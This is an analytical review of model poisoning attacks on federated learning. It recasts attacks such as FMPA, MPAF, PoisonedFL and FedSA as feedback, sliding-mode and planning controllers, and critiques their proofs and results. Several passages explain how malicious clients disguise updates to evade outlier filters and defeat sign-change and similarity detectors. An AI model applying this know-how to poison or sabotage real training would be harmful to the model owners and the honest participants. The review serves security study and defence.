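The denial-of-service variant of FMPA uses the same forecast and retraining, with τ set to the accuracy of random guessing. It also includes a step that disguises the update. Each malicious client first trains honestly, and the attacker measures how far each honest update is from the forecast change, ŵ_(t+1) − w_t. The largest distance is the radius R. If the malicious update is further than R from the forecast change, the attacker moves it back within R.

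The idea is that a server looking for outliers should then find some honest update more unusual than the malicious ones. The paper's proof defines R from all clients' updates and their true average, but the algorithm has only the malicious clients' data and a forecast, so the guarantee is approximate. The radius also doesn't hide that all the malicious clients send the same update.

On CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, the disguised variant still cut accuracy from 84.5% to about 39%. Across the datasets and rules, its average effect was 2.4 to 3.5 times that of four earlier attacks.

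The accuracy-control variant skips the radius. Under plain averaging, u has to have exactly the length and direction that bring the average to w*, so pulling it back would leave the model short of the target. The attacker gains precision by giving up a concealment step. With a fifth of the clients malicious and η = 1, γ is 5, and each malicious update differs from an honest one by five times the change from ŵ to w*. The penalty λ discourages large changes, but the attack sets no upper limit. (The paper tells the attacker to skip the malicious clients' honest training along with the radius. The formula for u still needs h, so the attacker has to keep that part.)

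An owner who doesn't know what accuracy to expect may still overlook the attack's effect, but the updates could look abnormal to the server. Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy for their accuracy-control experiment, so their results don't directly show how unusual the updates looked.

### How close the model came to the target

Zhang and colleagues tested accuracy control with nine aggregation rules and intended drops of 2.5, 5 and 10 points. A fifth of the clients were malicious. The paper doesn't name the dataset for this test, but the accuracies without an attack match its results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Adaptive federated averaging (AFA), the one rule that is new here, discards updates whose direction differs too much from that of a weighted average. The last three columns give the control error in percentage points.

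| Rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | Error, 2.5-point drop | Error, 5-point drop | Error, 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 84.70 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Norm clipping | 84.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Multi-Krum | 84.53 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Trimmed mean | 84.20 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| AFA | 82.57 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Centred clipping | 83.88 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
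| Bulyan | 83.78 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 1.45 |
| Median | 80.62 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 2.17 |
| Divide-and-conquer | 84.15 | 0.58 | 1.21 | 3.29 |

The error was below one point in 22 of the 27 cases. The average error across the nine rules grew with the size of the intended drop, from 0.4 points for the smallest to 0.8 for the middle one and 1.3 for the largest. The worst case was divide-and-conquer with a 10-point drop, where the attack missed by 3.29 points, about a third of the intended drop. Under plain averaging, the only rule for which the derivation is exact, the error never exceeded 0.43 points. The distorted forecast therefore seems to have made the attack only slightly less precise, at least in this experiment.

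Zhang and colleagues spread the CIFAR-10 data evenly over the clients because earlier work had found evenly spread data the hardest to poison. That is a good reason when the aim is maximum damage, but for accuracy control the even spread helped the attacker. It made the attacker's validation set resemble the test data, so τ was easier to measure. The researchers also knew the accuracy without an attack. A real attacker would not know this, so it could aim for 80% but not for "5 points below normal".

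### Why the formula works beyond plain averaging

The small errors show that most of the robust rules let malicious updates through. If Multi-Krum had discarded them all, accuracy would have stayed near 84.5% and the error for the 10-point drop would have been about 10 points instead of 0.71.

Zhang and colleagues say that the attack carries over to other rules, "especially those based on filtered averaging". A filter that removes some updates and averages the rest still follows the averaging formula, so the attacker needs the same kind of correction with a different multiplier, γ. Suppose the server receives 100 updates, 20 of them malicious, and η = 1, so that γ is 5. If the filter removes 20 honest updates, 20 of the remaining 80 are malicious and the right value of γ falls to 4. If it removes ten honest and ten malicious updates instead, the right value rises to 8.

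An attacker who doesn't know γ can find it by trial and error. FMPA raises the multiplier from round to round and checks the effect on the validation data, so the attacker can adjust to the server's filter without knowing which one it is. The forecast also adjusts, because it is based on global models produced with the same filter. The method stops working if the filter removes every malicious update, or if raising the multiplier makes the updates so unusual that the filter removes more of them.

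The median does not follow the averaging formula. Suppose again that 20 of 100 clients are malicious and that, for some parameter, they all send a value below every honest one. The median then moves from the middle of the honest values to about their 38th percentile. Sending even lower values does not move it further, so increasing the multiplier eventually stops helping. The distance the median moves depends on the spread of the honest updates, which the attacker cannot see and which varies between parameters. The global model therefore misses w* and lands at a point whose accuracy the attacker has never measured. The median mainly makes the attack less precise, and the denial-of-service variant still lowered accuracy by about 41 points under it.

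Divide-and-conquer fits the paper's explanation less well, because it filters and then averages yet produced the largest error in the table. A likely reason is that it looks for the direction in which the clients differ most, and a fifth of the clients sending one identical, unusual update can create that direction. The malicious group stands out more as the intended drop grows, which would explain why the error grew so quickly. The 3.29-point error probably means that accuracy fell by less than intended, since even the denial-of-service variant lowered it by only about 8 points under this rule. So the error depends more on whether the filter can recognise the malicious updates at the strength the target requires than on whether the rule filters and averages.

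Zhang and colleagues included ordinary Krum in their denial-of-service tests but not in the accuracy-control test. Krum applies a single update unchanged, so if it selected one that the attacker had scaled up for averaging, the model would overshoot the target. The formula does not work when clients do not send parameter changes. Chen and colleagues point out that the existing accuracy-control attack does not apply to ranking-based federated learning.

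## Pulling the model toward a target with feedback

FMPA does not correct its own past errors. The standard engineering method for correcting errors is feedback control, in which a controller repeatedly measures how far a system is from its target and bases its next action on the gap. Several attacks on federated learning use the global models they receive in a similar way, although most aim for as much damage as possible rather than a chosen accuracy.

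### The parts of a feedback loop

In a heated room, for example, the temperature is the state of the system, and the owner's desired temperature is the target. The error is the difference between the two. The controller acts on the room through the heating, which is the control input. Heat leaking out through the walls is a disturbance, an influence that the controller does not choose and may be unable to measure.

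| Term | Heated room | Federated training under attack |
|---|---|---|
| State | Temperature | Global model, w_t |
| Target | Chosen temperature | Target model, w* |
| Error | Difference between the two temperatures | w* − w_t |
| Control input | Heat from the radiator | Malicious updates |
| Disturbance | Heat lost through the walls | Honest clients' updates |

The error in this table is a list of differences between parameters. It is not the control error, which compares accuracies.

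The attacker can measure the state exactly but cannot see the disturbance. The disturbance is partly systematic, because honest training keeps pushing the global model away from a less accurate target.

Chen and colleagues' attack on ranking-based federated learning switches its malicious updates fully on or off, as an ordinary thermostat does with heating. A proportional controller instead sets the heating in proportion to the error, so a room four degrees too cold gets twice as much heat as one that is two degrees too cold.

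### Why a proportional pull stops short

In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong assume an attacker who runs many fake clients, for example on phone emulators, and has no training data at all. The attacker picks a base model w′ with low accuracy, such as one with random parameters. In every round, each fake client sends

u = λ × (w′ − w_t),

where λ is a fixed scaling factor. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), which compares attacks by cost and impact, calls this the simplest attack of its kind. It is also a proportional controller, with w′ as the target and λ as the strength of the response. Cao and Gong do not describe it in these terms, so this interpretation is the report's own.

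A proportional controller can settle short of its target. In a heated room, for example, the error is zero at the target temperature, so the heating is off, but the walls still lose heat. The room therefore settles at a lower temperature, where the heating just replaces the loss. The remaining gap is the steady-state error.

The one-parameter example shows the same effect. With w′ = 0 and one malicious client out of ten, the round becomes

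w_(t+1) = w_t + 0.09 × (1 − w_t) − 0.1 × λ × w_t.

The model stops moving when the honest push and the malicious pull cancel, which happens at

w = 0.9 / (0.9 + λ).

With λ = 0.9, the model stops halfway, at 0.5. At that point the malicious client sends −0.45, which averaging reduces to −0.045, and this cancels the 0.045 that the honest clients add. With λ = 8.1, the model stops at 0.1. To hold the model at exactly 0, the malicious client would have to send −0.9 in every round, but the formula gives an update of zero when the model is at 0.

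A larger λ reduces the steady-state error, but when λ is above 9.1, the model overshoots its resting point and swings around it. Above 19.1, the swings grow without limit, so the steady-state error cannot fall below about 0.045. With λ = 10, the amplification factor in this example, the attack is the same as model replacement in every round, and the model settles with an error of about 0.083.

Control engineers have several remedies. One is to predict the disturbance and cancel it in advance, as FMPA attempts to do. Another is an integral term, which adds up all past errors. The sum keeps changing while any error remains, so the system can settle only at the target, where the sum supplies the constant effort needed to hold it. Honest federated learning already uses this idea. In *Function-Space ADMM for Decentralized Federated Learning*, Taya, Nishiyama and Sezaki (2026) interpret a stabilising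 term in their serverless training method as proportional-integral control, with the integral part suppressing long-term drift. A third remedy is sliding mode control, which Pan and colleagues use in their attack.

Steady-state error matters little to Cao and Gong because they aim for denial of service, and a global model that stops partway between a good model and a random one may already be useless. But if w′ is a model with a carefully chosen accuracy, stopping short gives the attacker a different model with an unknown accuracy. The paper's final proposal, using a backdoored model as the base, would have the same problem, because a global model that only comes near the base might not have the backdoor.

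### What happens at very high strength

Cao and Gong's default λ is one million. In their MNIST experiment, with 1,000 genuine clients, 100 fake ones and η = 0.01, the averaging formula gives a pull of about 900 times the distance to the base model. Under plain averaging, the global model would overshoot the base model by a wide margin that grows each round. So the attack probably ruins the global model by pushing its parameters to extreme values, not by making it resemble the base model. The results fit this explanation. Fake clients numbering 1% of the genuine ones were enough to reduce accuracy to random guessing on all three datasets, and two cruder attacks, one of which sent only scaled random noise, did just as well.

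Direction matters more under robust aggregation rules. With the trimmed mean on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes, 10% fake clients cut accuracy by 32%, while the cruder attacks cut it by at most 4%. With 25% fake clients, accuracy fell by 49%. Accuracy fell as λ increased and then levelled off, as expected when a rule limits how far extreme values can move the result. At that point the attack behaves more like an on-off controller, since each parameter gets about the same push however far it is from the base model.

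Clipping reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In a test on Fashion-MNIST, the server clipped long updates and then applied the trimmed mean. The best accuracy it could reach under attack was 68%, compared with 85% with neither attack nor clipping. A tighter limit weakened the attack further but also shortened honest updates, so the model learned less.

The history attack, one of the cruder attacks, pushes against the most recent change in the global model. In control theory this is a derivative term, so the attack's update is zero when the model stops moving. In the one-parameter example, a moderate history attack slows honest training, but the model still reaches w = 1.

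### Keeping the same direction

Cao and Gong suspected that the cruder attacks failed against robust rules because they pushed in different directions in different rounds and partly cancelled themselves out. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, made the same criticism of Cao and Gong's own attack, MPAF. They measured the share of entries in a malicious update that changed sign from one round to the next while the server used the trimmed mean on MNIST. For MPAF the share was always above 35%. For the Fang attack, which optimises the damage separately in each round, it was about 10% for nearly 1,000 rounds and above 40% in roughly the last 1,500. The attack did considerable damage in the early rounds, but the model later recovered.

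An attack that has a target should reverse direction when it overshoots, so these sign changes are not necessarily a fault. The MPAF figure is still surprisingly high. With a fixed base model, an entry changes sign only when its parameter crosses the base model's value, so more than a third of the parameters would have to cross in every round. Overshooting could explain the figure, as could drawing a new random base model each round, which the paper's brief description of MPAF does not rule out.

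Xie and colleagues' attack, PoisonedFL, avoids the problem by not using a target model. At the start, the attacker assigns each parameter a random sign, and every malicious update pushes the parameter in that direction. A robust rule may remove most of the push in each round, but what remains adds up over the rounds. A model that moves far enough in a random direction loses its accuracy, so the attacker does not need to prepare a bad model first.

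The attacker also has to decide how hard to push each parameter. It takes the last change in the global model, subtracts a rescaled copy of its own last update, and treats the remainder as an estimate of what the honest clients contributed. It pushes harder on parameters that the honest clients seem to change a lot. It makes the length of its update proportional to the length of the last global change, because a server that has just received large updates is likely to accept another.

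To get feedback, the attacker runs a statistical test on how the global model has changed over roughly the past 50 rounds, counting the parameters that moved in their randomly assigned directions. If the server has been filtering out the malicious updates, each parameter should have moved in its assigned direction with probability one half. If the count is too high to be due to chance, the attacker keeps the attack at the same strength. Otherwise, it assumes that a filter has caught the updates and reduces the strength.

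The test is so sensitive that in McMahan and colleagues' smallest MNIST network (199,210 parameters), a match of 50.3% would pass at the 1% significance level that Xie and colleagues use. It can therefore show that some of the attack is getting through, but not that much of it is. The test also regulates only the attack's strength. PoisonedFL has no error to reduce and no stopping point, so in its published form it cannot hold a model at a set accuracy.

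### How much damage the fixed direction does

Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL on five datasets with 1,200 honest clients. They added 240 fake clients, about 17% of the total, and the server selected a tenth of all clients in each round. Across plain averaging and eight defences, the attack raised the model's error rate by 15.84 to 90.67 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 cases, the final model was close to random guessing or worse. With Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, for example, PoisonedFL raised the error rate from 34.75% to 90.00%, while MPAF raised it only to 34.77%.

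Adjusting the strength made a large difference only against some defences. When Xie and colleagues replaced the adjustment with a huge fixed scale, the attack did about as well against the median, the trimmed mean and norm clipping, which limit extreme values without discarding whole updates. It did much worse against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which remove entire updates or clients.

The fixed direction also helps the server detect the attack, because honest updates change sign much more often. Xie and colleagues built a detector that counts each client's sign changes, and it found the fake clients accurately. They then modified the attack to reverse a small random share of its signs. On CIFAR-10, once that share passed about 8%, detection accuracy fell to zero and the attack still worked. A second detector looked for clients that send nearly identical updates, and enough random noise defeated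 it.

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) found PoisonedFL much less effective than the original experiments had. The attack was run in eight settings against Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME, and it lowered accuracy by less than ten points in 23 of the 24 combinations. With Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3.5 points, compared with 55 in the original experiment. Training length is a more likely cause of the difference than data spread or client participation. PoisonedFL relies on small pushes adding up over many rounds, and Mouri and colleagues trained for only about 250 rounds on CIFAR-10, whereas the sign-change measurements on MNIST imply well over 2,000. Most of the new tests also used evenly spread data and a few dozen clients who all took part in every round, but Xie and colleagues had varied both the data spread and the participation rate and found little effect from either.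 The two groups also used different networks, so the comparison is not conclusive.

Mouri and colleagues propose an attack in which the malicious clients never communicate. Each client trains honestly on its own data and then adds a push in the opposite direction. To keep the push from standing out, the client bases its size on how much the global model has typically changed between rounds, which late in training is roughly how far apart honest updates are. The attack therefore uses past models to disguise the update, not to steer toward a target. The stronger version did serious damage under most defences, but the loss was less than nine points under FLTrust, where the server has clean data of its own.

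### Planning several rounds ahead

A proportional controller reacts only to the present error. An attacker may do better by accepting a large cost now to save effort later. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, sets out a general framework for such planning. The attacker chooses its actions u_0, u_1 and so on up to round T to minimise

(cost of the final model) + (sum of the costs of the actions),

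given a rule w_(t+1) = f(w_t, u_t) for how the model responds. The first cost can be the distance between the final model and w*, or infinite unless the two are equal. The second can measure how far each action departs from normal behaviour, which stands for effort or the risk of detection.

Zhu writes about a single learner whose training data the attacker changes. In federated learning, the actions would be malicious updates, and f would include the aggregation rule and everything the honest clients do. The paper formulates the attacker's problem but does not solve it, and it has no experiments. Zhu points out that f is usually complicated and that an outside attacker does not fully know it. In that case the attacker can plan for the worst case, as in robust control, or learn by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning.

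Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the idea on learners that update after every example. Their attacker sees each example before the learner does and may alter it. The attacker knows the learner's update rule and starting parameters but not future examples. It uses a method called model predictive control, in which it plans a long sequence of changes using examples like those it has already seen, makes only the first change, and then plans again.

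In a small test, the learner had to find the centres of two clusters, at −1 and +1, while the attacker tried to move the learner's estimates to −3 and +3. The attacker aimed to minimise a combination of the estimates' distance from these targets and the size of its own changes.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Minimises only the current step's cost | 3,372 |
| Policy from reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
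| Plans 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Knows all future examples | 1,256 |

The planner made large changes early to bring the estimates to the target and then needed only small ones to keep them there. The short-sighted attacker never made those large early changes and hardly moved the learner. The pattern was similar in ten tests on real data. In seven of them, the planner could look 80 steps ahead, and it matched the attacker with perfect foresight. In the other three, limited computing time restricted the planner to 20 steps, and the reinforcement-learning policy did better.

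Zhang, Zhu and Lessard also prove that the planner's extra cost is at most proportional to the error in its estimate of the data distribution. This guarantee is weak in practice because, with the settings in their experiments, the bound is lower than the largest possible cost only if the estimation error is below about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2. The models were also tiny by federated standards. They reduced larger datasets to 30 features, and training the reinforcement-learning policy still took up to 24 hours.

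### Learning an attack in a simulator

In *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, Li, Sun and Zheng (2022) extended planning to federated neural networks. Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than a real training run allows, so the attacker builds a simulation of the server and the honest clients to practise in.

The malicious clients wait 100 rounds before attacking. During this time, they use the changes in the global model to reconstruct images that resemble the honest clients' data, a technique known as gradient inversion. The attacker adds these images to its own data and uses the combined data to simulate honest training. A reinforcement-learning algorithm tries different attacks in the simulator, with the increase in the model's loss as its reward. The algorithm can continue training during the real attack because a real server often waits between one and ten minutes for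 its clients in each round, while a simulated round has no such delay.

Choosing a value for every model parameter would make the search far too large. The policy therefore takes as input only the last hidden layer and the number of malicious clients in the round. It outputs three numbers that set the size of the update, the number of training steps used to produce it, and the balance between doing damage and resembling an honest client's update.

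The attacker needs to know the server's aggregation rule and learning rate, the number of clients, the fraction selected in each round and the total number of rounds. PoisonedFL and MPAF require none of this information.

The main experiments used MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the server selected ten clients in each round. Under Krum, accuracy fell quickly to about 10%. When the server clipped updates and then took the median, accuracy fell to about 50% on average. In one run, the server happened to select five malicious clients around round 200, and accuracy dropped sharply under every attack tested. Accuracy soon recovered under the other attacks, but the learned policy, which looks ahead, kept it low. The learned attack still worked with eight malicious clients, but with seven, neither it nor the older attacks did significant damage.

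The reconstructed images helped but were not essential. In one test, accuracy stayed below 10% with them and rose back to 20% without them. Li, Sun and Zheng also prove a limit on how much an inaccurate simulator can weaken the attack. The proof assumes plain averaging, participation by every client and a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. It does not cover the main experiments, because neural networks do not have such a loss and the experiments used robust rules and random client selection.

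In principle, the same method could control accuracy if the reward were closeness to τ. Li, Sun and Zheng suggest extending it to backdoors and to fairness between clients, but they tested it only for damaging the model. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) applies a similar simulator to backdoors. *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one.

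*Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) also uses simulation for defence, training a defence against simulated reinforcement-learning attacks and then letting it adapt during the real training. In the paper's experiments, the defence performed well against model poisoning and backdoors, including attacks whose type the server did not know in advance.

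## Sliding mode control of the training trajectory

If an attacker pushes the global model toward a target in proportion to the remaining error, the push weakens as the error shrinks, and the honest clients' updates keep the model short of the target. Sliding mode control adds a push that stays at full strength however small the error is. Pan and colleagues used this method in their Federated Learning Sliding Attack (FedSA) and proved that, under certain assumptions, the global model converges to a point the attacker chooses.

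### Sliding mode control with one variable

Suppose a machine can heat or cool a room by 3 degrees an hour, and the room loses up to 2 degrees an hour through its walls. A controller runs the machine at full heat whenever the room is below the target temperature and at full cooling whenever it is above. A room that starts 4 degrees too cold warms by at least 1 degree an hour, so it reaches the target within four hours. From then on, the machine switches rapidly between heating and cooling. If the room loses exactly 2 degrees an hour, the machine heats for five-sixths of the time and cools for one-sixth, which on average replaces the lost heat.

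The controller never measures the heat loss. Its designer only needs to know that the loss stays below the machine's power. *Analysis of explicit and implicit discrete-time equivalent-control based sliding mode controllers* (Huber, Acary and Brogliato, 2013) gives a general form of this condition, which is that the switching has to be stronger than the largest possible disturbance.

A designer can also choose how the error disappears by making the controller switch according to the sign of a quantity s, which is zero whenever the system is on the desired path. The states where s = 0 form the sliding surface. *Discrete-Time Sliding Mode Control Strategies* (Latosiński and Adamiak, 2024), a review of the field, divides the motion into a reaching phase, in which the system moves to the surface, and a sliding phase, in which it moves along the surface. Disturbances can alter the route during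 the reaching phase but not during the sliding phase, provided they enter the system through the same channel as the control. Honest updates meet this condition under plain averaging, because the server adds them to the same parameters as the malicious ones.

Pan and colleagues introduce the method with a single variable w that changes at the rate u, so dw/dt = u. The error is e = w* − w, and the surface is

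s = de/dt + k × e.

When s is zero, the error shrinks at a rate of k times its own size, which is exponential decay. The controller changes u according to

du/dt = −k × u + β × sign(s),

where sign(s) is +1 for positive s, −1 for negative s and 0 at zero. Substituting this into the definition of s gives ds/dt = −β × sign(s), so s moves toward zero at the constant speed β from either side.

### FedSA's error, surface and control law

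In FedSA, w is the global model and w* is a less accurate model that the attacker has prepared. The formulas apply to each parameter separately. The error is again e = w* − w, but the surface now contains an integral over time:

s = C_1 + ∫ (de/dt + k × e + C) dt.

The constant k is positive, C shifts the error's target value, and C_1 is the initial value of s. The attacker wants the error to change at the rate −k × e − C. As long as it does, the expression in brackets is zero and s stays constant. Otherwise, s adds up the deviations from this rate, much as an integral controller adds up past errors.

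The control law is

u = (1/G) × [k × e + C − Θ + β × sign(s)].

Here G is the derivative of the aggregation rule, which measures how much the global model moves for a small change in what the malicious clients send. Θ is the honest clients' contribution to the change in the global model. The switching gain β is a positive constant. Pan and colleagues call it η, but this report uses η for the server's learning rate.

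| Term | Role |
|---|---|
| k × e | Moves the model toward w* in proportion to the remaining distance. |
| C | Shifts the destination away from w*. |
| −Θ | Cancels the honest clients' push. |
| β × sign(s) | Corrects departures from the plan with a push of fixed size. |
| 1/G | Scales the result to make up for the dilution in aggregation. |

When m malicious clients send the same update under plain averaging, G is ηm/N and 1/G is the amplification factor γ. FedSA therefore scales its updates by the same factor as model replacement. The paper defines u as the rate of change of a malicious client's local model, but the examples below treat it as the update the client sends, which is the natural counterpart when training happens in rounds.

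### Proving the theorem

According to the theorem, the surface variable s reaches zero in finite time and stays there, and the error then converges exponentially to −C/k.

For the first part, write the global model's motion as the malicious contribution plus the honest one:

dw/dt = G × u + Θ.

Inserting the control law cancels both G and Θ, which leaves

dw/dt = k × e + C + β × sign(s).

Since w* is fixed, de/dt is the negative of this. The rate of change of s is therefore

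ds/dt = de/dt + k × e + C = −β × sign(s).

The distance between s and zero shrinks by β per unit of time, so s reaches zero after a time |s_0|/β, where s_0 is its starting value. It stays there because it would be pushed back immediately if it moved in either direction.

Pan and colleagues reach the same result through an energy function, V = s²/2, which falls at the rate β × √(2V). Because this rate is proportional to the square root of V, V reaches zero in finite time. If it were proportional to V itself, V would approach zero without ever reaching it.

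For the second part, s is now constant at zero, so its rate of change is zero as well and

de/dt = −k × e − C.

The sum e + C/k then shrinks at a rate of k times itself. Counting time from the moment s reaches zero, and writing e_0 for the error at that moment,

e(t) = (e_0 + C/k) × exp(−kt) − C/k.

The first term dies away. The error settles at −C/k, and the global model settles at w* + C/k.

The paper and Pan and colleagues' published conference version both misprint this solution as (1/k) × e_0^(−kt) − C/k. At t = 0 that formula gives (1 − C)/k whatever the starting error was, so it cannot be right. The misprint does not affect the theorem, but the paper's list of contributions goes further than the proof in claiming that FedSA reaches its objectives within a finite time. Only s does so, while the distance to the destination halves every 0.69/k units of time and never becomes exactly zero.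 This makes little practical difference once the model is close.

The attacker can set C_1 to zero, so that s starts at zero and there is no reaching phase. If the attacker also knows G and Θ exactly, s never leaves zero and the switching term does nothing. If it instead misjudges the honest push by at most D, the distance between s and zero still shrinks by at least β − D per unit of time, so the attack tolerates the error as long as β is larger than D. The published proof splits the gain into two parts, apparently to leave such a margin, but then assumes that the honest push cancels exactly.

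### Choosing the speed and the destination

A larger k closes the gap faster, and Pan and colleagues observed this when they varied k in an experiment. They present this control as an advantage over FMPA, which tries to reach its target in every round and so has no setting for speed.

The constant C lets the attacker change its objective during the attack without preparing another target model. After C changes, the global model converges exponentially to the new value of w* + C/k. Doubling k speeds up convergence but halves the shift C/k, so the attacker must also double C to reach the same point faster.

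### The example with one parameter

Let honest training have converged at w = 1 in the one-parameter example, and let the attacker want w = 0. Set k = 0.2 and C = 0, leave out the switching term, and take one step per round. The model should then cover a fifth of the remaining distance each time. Since the nine honest clients add 0.09 × (1 − w), the malicious client has to send

u = 10 × [−0.2 × w − 0.09 × (1 − w)] = −0.9 − 1.1 × w.

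| Round | Model before | Honest push | Malicious update | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.000 | −2.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.018 | −1.78 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.032 | −1.60 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.044 | −1.46 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.078 | −1.05 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.089 | −0.92 | 0.01 |

Model replacement covers the same distance with a single update of −10. The largest update here is a fifth of that, but the model takes 11 rounds to fall below 0.1. Once the model is at 0, the attacker has to send −0.9 every round to keep it there with either attack. With C = 0.02, the model would settle at 0.1 instead, and the update needed to hold it there would be −0.81.

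At k = 1, the first update is −10 and the model reaches the target in one round. The law is then the exact formula for model replacement, including the honest updates that Bagdasaryan and colleagues leave out. Without its switching term, FedSA is model replacement spread over several rounds. Under plain averaging, an attacker who knew G and Θ exactly could also reach the target exactly by replacement, and in fewer rounds, although Pan and colleagues stress that earlier attacks lack a guarantee of convergence. Any advantage in precision must come from how FedSA handles the attacker's mistakes.

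### Chattering

The proof treats time as continuous, so the attacker can react instantly. But federated learning proceeds in rounds, so in practice the attacker can make at most one correction per round.

Training in discrete rounds first limits how fast the attacker can steer the model. The theorem holds for any positive k, but with one step per round and C = 0, each round multiplies the error by 1 − k. For k between 1 and 2, the model overshoots the target every round, and above 2 the error grows. Very small steps would approximate continuous time, but training may end before the model gets close to the target. Pan and colleagues trained for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10 and MNIST but only 20 on Tiny ImageNet. Removing 99% of the error in 20 rounds requires reducing it by about a fifth each round.

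The switching term causes a different problem. In rounds, the equation for s becomes

s_(t+1) = s_t − β × sign(s_t).

Once s is closer to zero than β, the next step carries it past zero, and the one after that carries it back. Huber and colleagues use an equation of the same form to show that the sign then flips at every step, which is called chattering. In the one-parameter example with β = 0.05, the model alternates between 0.028 and −0.028 instead of settling at 0. The malicious client alternately sends −1.43 and −0.37, when a steady −0.9 would have been enough.

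According to Latosiński and Adamiak, Milosavljević observed in 1985 that a controller working in discrete steps cannot produce ideal sliding, only motion near the surface. In 1995, Gao, Wang and Homaifa defined this "quasi-sliding mode" as a zigzag in which the system crosses the surface at every step but stays within a band of known width. The band widens with the switching gain, the size of the disturbances and the time between steps. An engineer can often narrow it by measuring and switching more frequently, but the attacker cannot, because the server decides when each round takes place.

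Part of the oscillation is avoidable. *Chattering-Free Digital Sliding-Mode Control With State Observer and Disturbance Rejection* (Acary, Brogliato and Orlov, 2011) distinguishes numerical chattering, which comes only from working in discrete steps, from oscillation caused by a changing disturbance. Its controller removes the chattering by using less than its full strength near the surface, so that the state lands on the surface instead of jumping over it. Sliding mode control cancels a disturbance exactly in continuous time, but this controller can only reduce its effect to a level proportional to the step length. In federated learning, the server adds the honest updates and the malicious correction at the same moment, so any part of the honest updates that the attacker didn't predict stays in the model until at least the next round.

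FedSA uses the plain sign function, which produces both kinds. The paper's supplement also offers a simpler law that consists of the switching term alone, with a very large gain:

u = (1/G) × β × sign(s).

In continuous time, this works without any estimate of the honest push, provided β is larger than all the terms it replaces. It is crude when training proceeds in rounds. The example would need β above 0.2, and with β = 0.25 the malicious client can send only −2.5 or +2.5 (or nothing, if s is exactly zero). Near w = 0, the negative update lowers the model by 0.16 and the positive one raises it by 0.34, so the model keeps jumping around the target.

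Continuous time also implies that the attacker is always present. If the attacker misses a round, the error in the example rises from 0 to 0.1. With k = 0.2 and no switching, the attacker then needs about three rounds to halve it, whereas replacement would remove it in one.

### When the aggregation rule does not respond

The control law divides by G, so it works only if a small change in the malicious updates affects the global model. This is always true under plain averaging, but many robust aggregation rules ignore part of what clients send, which can make G zero.

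| Rule | Effect of a small change in a malicious update |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Always moves the global model, by the change times η/N. |
| Median | None on a parameter unless the malicious value is at the middle of the ranking. |
| Trimmed mean | None on a parameter if the rule drops the malicious value as one of the extremes. |
| Multi-Krum, divide-and-conquer | None if the rule discards the update. |
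| Norm clipping | A longer update has no more effect once it exceeds the limit, but a change of direction does. |

The law is undefined whenever the server rejects the malicious updates, because G is then zero and has no inverse. The theorem also assumes that the derivative is continuous, which a filter violates because a tiny change can decide whether it keeps or discards an update. The failure is less obvious with norm clipping. For a model with many parameters, G is a matrix. If the model were not moving far enough, an attacker would want to make the update longer, but above the length limit this changes nothing, so the matrix has no inverse there.

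Since the attacker does not know the aggregation rule, it estimates G by dividing the latest change in the global model by the change in what the malicious clients sent. This ratio wrongly includes the honest clients' push. In the example, dividing each round's movement by the attacker's own update gives the correct value of 0.1 in round 1, but 0.090 in round 2 and 0.080 in round 3. As the model approaches the target, the estimate falls toward zero, because the client still sends about −0.9 while the model hardly moves. The inverse of the estimate then grows without limit. Subtracting the honest push first would correct the ratio, but the attacker doesn't know that push either. Each round gives it only one equation, (change in the model) = G × u + Θ, in which both G and the honest push Θ are unknown.

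Even so, Pan and colleagues came close to most of their targets under nine aggregation rules, including filters and the median. The theorem cannot explain all of these results, because several of the rules do not meet its conditions.

### Estimating the honest clients' push

The attacker has to choose its updates without seeing the current value of Θ. The paper uses Θ in the control law but gives no method for estimating it.

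How much this matters depends on how predictable the push is. If the attacker in the example sets Θ to zero and does not use the switching term, FedSA becomes an ordinary proportional pull and the model stops at 0.31. If it uses the honest push from the previous round instead, the model still converges to 0, and the error eventually shrinks by 18% a round instead of 20%. The estimate is always out of date, but the push changes less and less as the model settles, so the mistake disappears. (This assumes that the attacker knows G and can work out the previous push from successive global models.)

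Latosiński and Adamiak describe similar methods in engineering, in which a controller compensates for the disturbance it has just observed. This can make the band around the surface shrink with the square of the time between steps rather than in proportion to it. These methods assume a limit on how fast the disturbance changes. Honest updates have a slowly changing part, which comes from the honest clients' shared tendency to improve the model, and a random part. The random part depends on which clients the server selects and which examples they train on, so it can't be predicted from the previous round's.

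The switching term must compensate for whatever the estimate misses, and FedSA uses the same gain β for every parameter. Since honest training changes a few parameters much more than the others, a gain large enough for those few would probably be far too large for the rest, which would chatter for no benefit.

### From a point to an accuracy

If all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees that the global model converges to the parameter vector w* + C/k. The proof does not involve accuracy. However, Chen and colleagues write that the control law theoretically guarantees convergence to "the attacker's precise target", meaning a target accuracy, and Pan and colleagues also promise control over the model's accuracy in their abstract.

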